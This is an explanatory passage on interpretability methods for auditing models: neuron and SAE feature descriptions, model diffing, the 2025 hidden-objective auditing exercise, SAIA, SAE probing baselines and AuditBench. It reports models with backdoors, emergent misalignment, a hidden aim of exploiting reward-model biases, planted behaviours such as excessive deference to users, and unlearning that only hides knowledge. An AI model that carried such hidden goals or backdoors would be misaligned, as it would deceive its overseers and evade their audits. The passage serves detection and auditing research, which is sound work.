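If a concept appears in 1% of images (β = 0.01) and raters independently err 13% of the time (η = 0.13), an image that one rater says contains the concept has a 6% chance of containing it. The chance rises to 31% if two raters say yes and 75% if three do. If a model has already selected images that have an even chance of containing the concept, one yes is right 87% of the time and two are right 98% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues used a model's estimates to choose informative images and to weigh the raters' answers. With two raters and 90 images per neuron, they could then estimate the correlation between a description and a neuron's activations to within about 12–16%, for $0.72 per description.

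The choice of images affected which methods did well. Earlier crowd studies usually showed only the images that most activated a neuron, so raters couldn't tell when a description was too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues sampled from the whole dataset instead. The agent MAIA had described artificial neurons about as well as human experts, but in this test its descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.12, compared with 0.19 for a simpler method that fits concepts from a fixed list to the full range of activations. Crowd workers may also favour simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge, so a few experts are a better choice than many crowd workers for units that respond to medicine or program code.

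## Using the descriptions to find faults in models

A description can pass every test described so far and still be useless if nobody needs to know what that unit does. One of the main uses of a catalogue is auditing a model, which means looking for faults its developers didn't intend or don't know about, such as a hidden goal or a reliance on irrelevant cues. Auditors can then check whether the descriptions helped them find a real fault, and whether a simpler method would have found it too.

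### From a concern to a confirmed fault

Suppose a bank uses a language model to advise customers and worries that it treats older people differently. An auditor searches the catalogue for descriptions that mention age, retirement or grandchildren, and finds thirty features. The auditor reads the passages that activate each one, discards the features whose descriptions are plainly wrong, and checks when the rest activate in real conversations. One feature, described as "grandparents and family visits", often activates just before the model recommends a savings account. The auditor suspects that the model recommends safer products to customers who mention grandchildren.

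The auditor should test this suspicion without using the feature or its name. They can write 200 pairs of messages that differ only in whether the customer mentions a grandchild, and count how often the recommendation changes. If it changes consistently, the fault is real, even if the description that prompted the test was wrong. To help repair the fault, the auditor can then remove the feature and repeat the test to see whether the feature is part of the cause.

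An auditor with no specific fault in mind can start by comparing two models, an approach called model diffing. Anthropic likens it to the tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed, so that they don't have to reread the whole program to approve an update. The auditor then needs to read only the descriptions of units that differ. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) looked for such units in models with emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. It found SAE features that had become stronger in the misaligned versions of Llama and Qwen models.

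### What neurons add to an audit

In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons for several of these tasks. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions, and J-lens readouts of what they add to the output.

The neurons matched trained methods at steering. They usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but generally better than keyword search or similarity search. So someone with a few hundred labelled examples of harmful requests should probably train a classifier, but neurons can provide a better detector than keyword search when someone has only a phrase describing the concern.

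The study also compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning. The finetuned models were model organisms, meaning models that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it. Some had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. Others had emergent misalignment, or had picked up a trait from another model's outputs that seemed unrelated to that trait (subliminal learning). Shone and Dunlap found neurons behind the trained behaviours and used them to build auditing methods that work from the weights. They concluded that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had. If this holds generally, descriptions written for the original model should remain mostly usable after finetuning, so researchers would not have to describe every neuron again.

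They then applied the comparison to "unlearning", which is supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, in this case knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped to show how. Internal evidence is useful here because a model can get the same low benchmark score whether its knowledge is hidden or gone.

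These results are encouraging for neurons, but they don't show how much the descriptions helped. The agent also had the activating passages and the J-lens readouts, and might have chosen many of the same neurons from those alone. Repeating the selection without the descriptions would show how much worse the detectors and audits became.

Model organisms may also be unusually easy to audit. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared models before and after finetuning on a narrow subject. They measured the difference in activations on the first few tokens of random text unrelated to that subject. Adding this difference to a model's activations made it write text resembling the finetuning data. A fault that emerges from months of varied training may leave no such trace.

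### The 2025 auditing exercise

In March 2025, Anthropic reported an exercise in which four teams of researchers investigated a model without being told what was wrong with it. Like the model later used to test natural language autoencoders, this model had the hidden aim of exploiting supposed biases in reward models. Three teams discovered this aim, using methods that included SAE features, attempts to provoke odd behaviour, and analysis of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not.

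It is unclear how much the SAE contributed to this success. The successful teams had access to the training data as well as the model's internals, and the data included documents that explained the biases. An SAE feature can lead an auditor to such documents, because the same feature may fire on the odd behaviour and on the text the model learned it from. But semantic search, which finds documents by the similarity of their embeddings, was a good baseline in the same exercise, and it needs no SAE or feature descriptions.

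The exercise therefore shows that people can find a hidden objective when SAE features are among their tools, but not that they needed the features. Features should matter more when the auditor can't see the training data, which is often the case for outside auditors. The best evidence for that situation comes from a different tool, the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with this tool sometimes succeeded without the data, though in no more than 15% of attempts.

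### Hidden cues in image models

An auditor can also describe the model's output directly, without a catalogue. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* presents SAIA, an agent that tries to explain a classifier's score for an object. If the object is a vase, for example, SAIA looks for anything else, such as flowers, that raises or lowers the score. Like MAIA, it retrieves the images with the highest scores, then generates and edits images to test its ideas.

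Unlike MAIA, SAIA tests its conclusions after reaching them. A separate copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet uses the conclusion to write prompts for two sets of images. Both sets contain the object, but only one has the suspected attribute. If the classifier's average scores on the two sets are too close, SAIA gets the results and starts another round of experiments. In one run, it first concluded that a classifier preferred teddy bears in educational settings, then revised this because pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, and a full ten rounds cost about $3.

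To check the agent against known answers, the researchers built 130 models with 18 types of planted faults. Each model combines an object detector with a second network that checks for an attribute. For example, a "bird" model might give its full score only if there is a beach in the background, and a discounted score otherwise. The discount was 0.9 in a strong version of the fault and 0.5 in a weaker one.

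The main measure was how often a description correctly predicted whether a new image would get a high or a low score. SAIA's results improved from round to round and ended above those of a MAIA-style agent, a MILAN-style method that used only the highest-scoring images, and the best of ten independent MAIA-style runs. But this measure is almost the same as the test SAIA uses to revise its conclusions, which gave SAIA an advantage over the single runs. For a more independent measure, a language model read the true description of each fault and chose the closer of two candidates. For strong faults, it chose SAIA's description 59–62% of the time, depending on which method SAIA was compared with. This is a real but modest improvement over the 50% expected if the methods were equally good.

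SAIA did worse on faults that contradict common associations, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when men wear the apron. The researchers think the underlying model's learned associations limit which hypotheses it proposes. An agent that mostly looks for familiar prejudices could miss unfamiliar ones, which people are also least likely to have noticed.

Ten further models each depended on two attributes. Five required both, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA found both attributes in four of them. In the other five, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only one. The MAIA-style agent never found both. The either-or case is difficult because a description with only one of the attributes can pass the self-test. If either wood or a beach raises a bench's score, wooden benches get high scores and metal benches get low ones unless the picture includes a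 beach, so the agent stops after finding wood. An auditor should keep looking after finding the first fault, and leave the first attribute out of every later test image, so that any high score must have another cause.

SAIA also examined two widely used models. It found that CLIP, which matches images with text, recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds and scientists by traditional laboratories. It also found that YOLOv8, trained to detect objects for autonomous driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and favours rear and 45-degree views of cyclists. The models' scores on newly generated images changed as these descriptions predicted.

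The crosswalk finding could matter a great deal, since pedestrians also cross where there is no crosswalk. But generated pictures without a crosswalk might also show smaller or partly hidden people, so it would be sensible to test the finding on real photographs, matched for the size and position of the pedestrian, before retraining the detector. The researchers leave users to judge whether it is harmful for a model to rely on a given feature.

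### Features against simple baselines

The strongest evidence against the practical value of SAE features comes from tests of how well they detect concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they trained a simple classifier on up to 128 SAE features, choosing those whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They compared this approach with five standard methods, including logistic regression, trained on the model's ordinary activations.

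"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would help someone who already had other classification methods, such as logistic regression. For each task, it picked the method that did best on validation data and measured that method's AUROC on separate test data, then repeated the process with SAE classifiers added to the choices. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test result got slightly worse. SAE classifiers also brought no improvement on average when there were few training examples, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test text differed from the training text, they often did worse than logistic regression.

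A weak baseline could have led to the opposite conclusion. The first comparisons used only the last token of each text, and SAE classifiers beat the alternatives on 2.2% of tasks. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the SAE classifiers each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, their win rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary classifiers could also combine information from the whole text. The researchers write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

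The features did help to find faults in two datasets. One dataset labels sentences as grammatical or not. A single feature that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and most of the disputed sentences were ungrammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. The other dataset contains human and AI-written text. A feature that was good at telling the two apart fired mainly on full stops, and it worked because the AI texts more often ended with one. Logistic regression also exposed both problems. For the second, the researchers ran the logistic regression classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most to punctuation.

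Still, on the sentences with wrong labels, the grammar feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on those labels. A classifier based on one existing feature can't easily learn the mistakes in its training data. Since the two methods were about equally accurate over all the sentences, the feature must have done slightly worse on the correctly labelled ones.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in March 2025. SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from the training examples. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, although some of the same people released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider change in the team's work, from trying to reverse-engineer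 whole networks to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on them.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. The team used to focus mainly on decomposing models into interpretable components, and now gives more weight to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Another is that models have misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators need to know what the models were representing when they acted. These reasons are about urgency, so the change is weaker evidence against SAEs than the DeepMind team's change, which followed directly from poor results.

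SAE features are least useful for detecting a known concept, because a probe can use the whole activation vector, including the part that an SAE fails to reconstruct. The negative results are a good reason to use a probe once the auditor has identified the fault, but they are much weaker evidence about how to find it.

### Wrong units and wrong names

When a search of the catalogue fails, the problem may be in the units or in their descriptions. Kantamneni and colleagues found clear examples of both. One feature achieved an AUROC of 0.989 on a task about whether a place is in Italy, so it evidently responded to Italian things. But its automated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", perhaps because many of the passages used to generate it listed Italian authors. Anyone who searched the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed the feature.

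Another feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC dropped to 0.64. They tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and the feature was less active on every translation than on the English, and did not activate on the French. The feature itself was inadequate for the task, and no new description could make it fire on French text. But with a more exact description, such as "the English phrase *living room*", people would at least have known not to rely on it for other languages.

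They also tested whether descriptions could improve a classifier by identifying irrelevant features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described eight features for each task, and OpenAI's o1 ranked them by how relevant the descriptions seemed. For the living-room task, o1 put a feature about scientific experiments last. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on the changed text by 0.024 for that task and 0.052 for another. These gains were small compared with the fall from 0.99 to 0.64, which came from the feature itself.

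A small set of hand-labelled examples is enough to tell these problems apart. The auditor first checks, without using the description, whether the unit's activations separate examples of the concern from similar text. If they do, but a scorer given the description can't make the same distinction, the unit needs a new name. If the activations don't separate the examples, the auditor needs a different unit, or a probe. The examples should cover the languages and settings where the model will be used, because the living-room feature would have passed a test in English alone.

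### False alarms and missed faults

A wrong label can cause a false alarm, in which the auditor suspects a fault that isn't there. In the bank example, most of the thirty features might have nothing to do with age. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take five hours, but testing with the paired messages would show that there is no fault. The damage is greater if someone skips the test. A developer might delay a release because a feature labelled "deception" was active, or remove the feature and damage a harmless ability that depended on it.

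A missed fault is worse because it gives the auditor nothing to check. If the feature behind the bank's problem were labelled "holiday plans", it would never appear in the search results, and the auditor might report that the model had no features related to customers' age. A real example is the neuron that adds "John" to the output, whose automated description in Shone and Dunlap's study doesn't mention the name.

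How reassuring an empty search should be depends on how often the search would find a fault that exists. Let p be the probability of a fault before the search, and s the chance that the search would lead to it. If false alarms never survive the final test, the probability of a fault after finding nothing is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + 1 − p]

With p = 10% and s = 80%, an empty search lowers the probability to about 2%. With s = 20%, it falls only to about 8%, so the auditor learns little.

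Several features often represent related things, so a search of their labels has more than one chance to find the concern. If three features are involved and each label has a 40% chance of omitting the concern, all three will omit it about 6% of the time, provided the errors are independent. The errors are probably correlated, because the same explainer wrote all three labels from the same corpus, and a kind of text that is rare in that corpus will be missing from the evidence for all three.

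For a serious concern, an auditor should therefore accept many false alarms to miss less. That means searching for broad terms, reading the activating passages as well as the labels, and including descriptions based on outputs. The auditor should also look for units without using descriptions, for example by finding those that are most active on a suspicious reply or have the largest estimated effect on it. The Italian feature would have been easy to find from its activations on a few Italian place names.

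The chance s is unknown for a real model, but auditors can estimate it by planting faults and counting how many the search finds. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models for this purpose, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users too readily or opposing the regulation of AI. Auditors can also use these models to compare a search of descriptions with other auditing methods. A search probably detects a larger share of planted faults than of natural ones, because of the traces that Minder and colleagues found.
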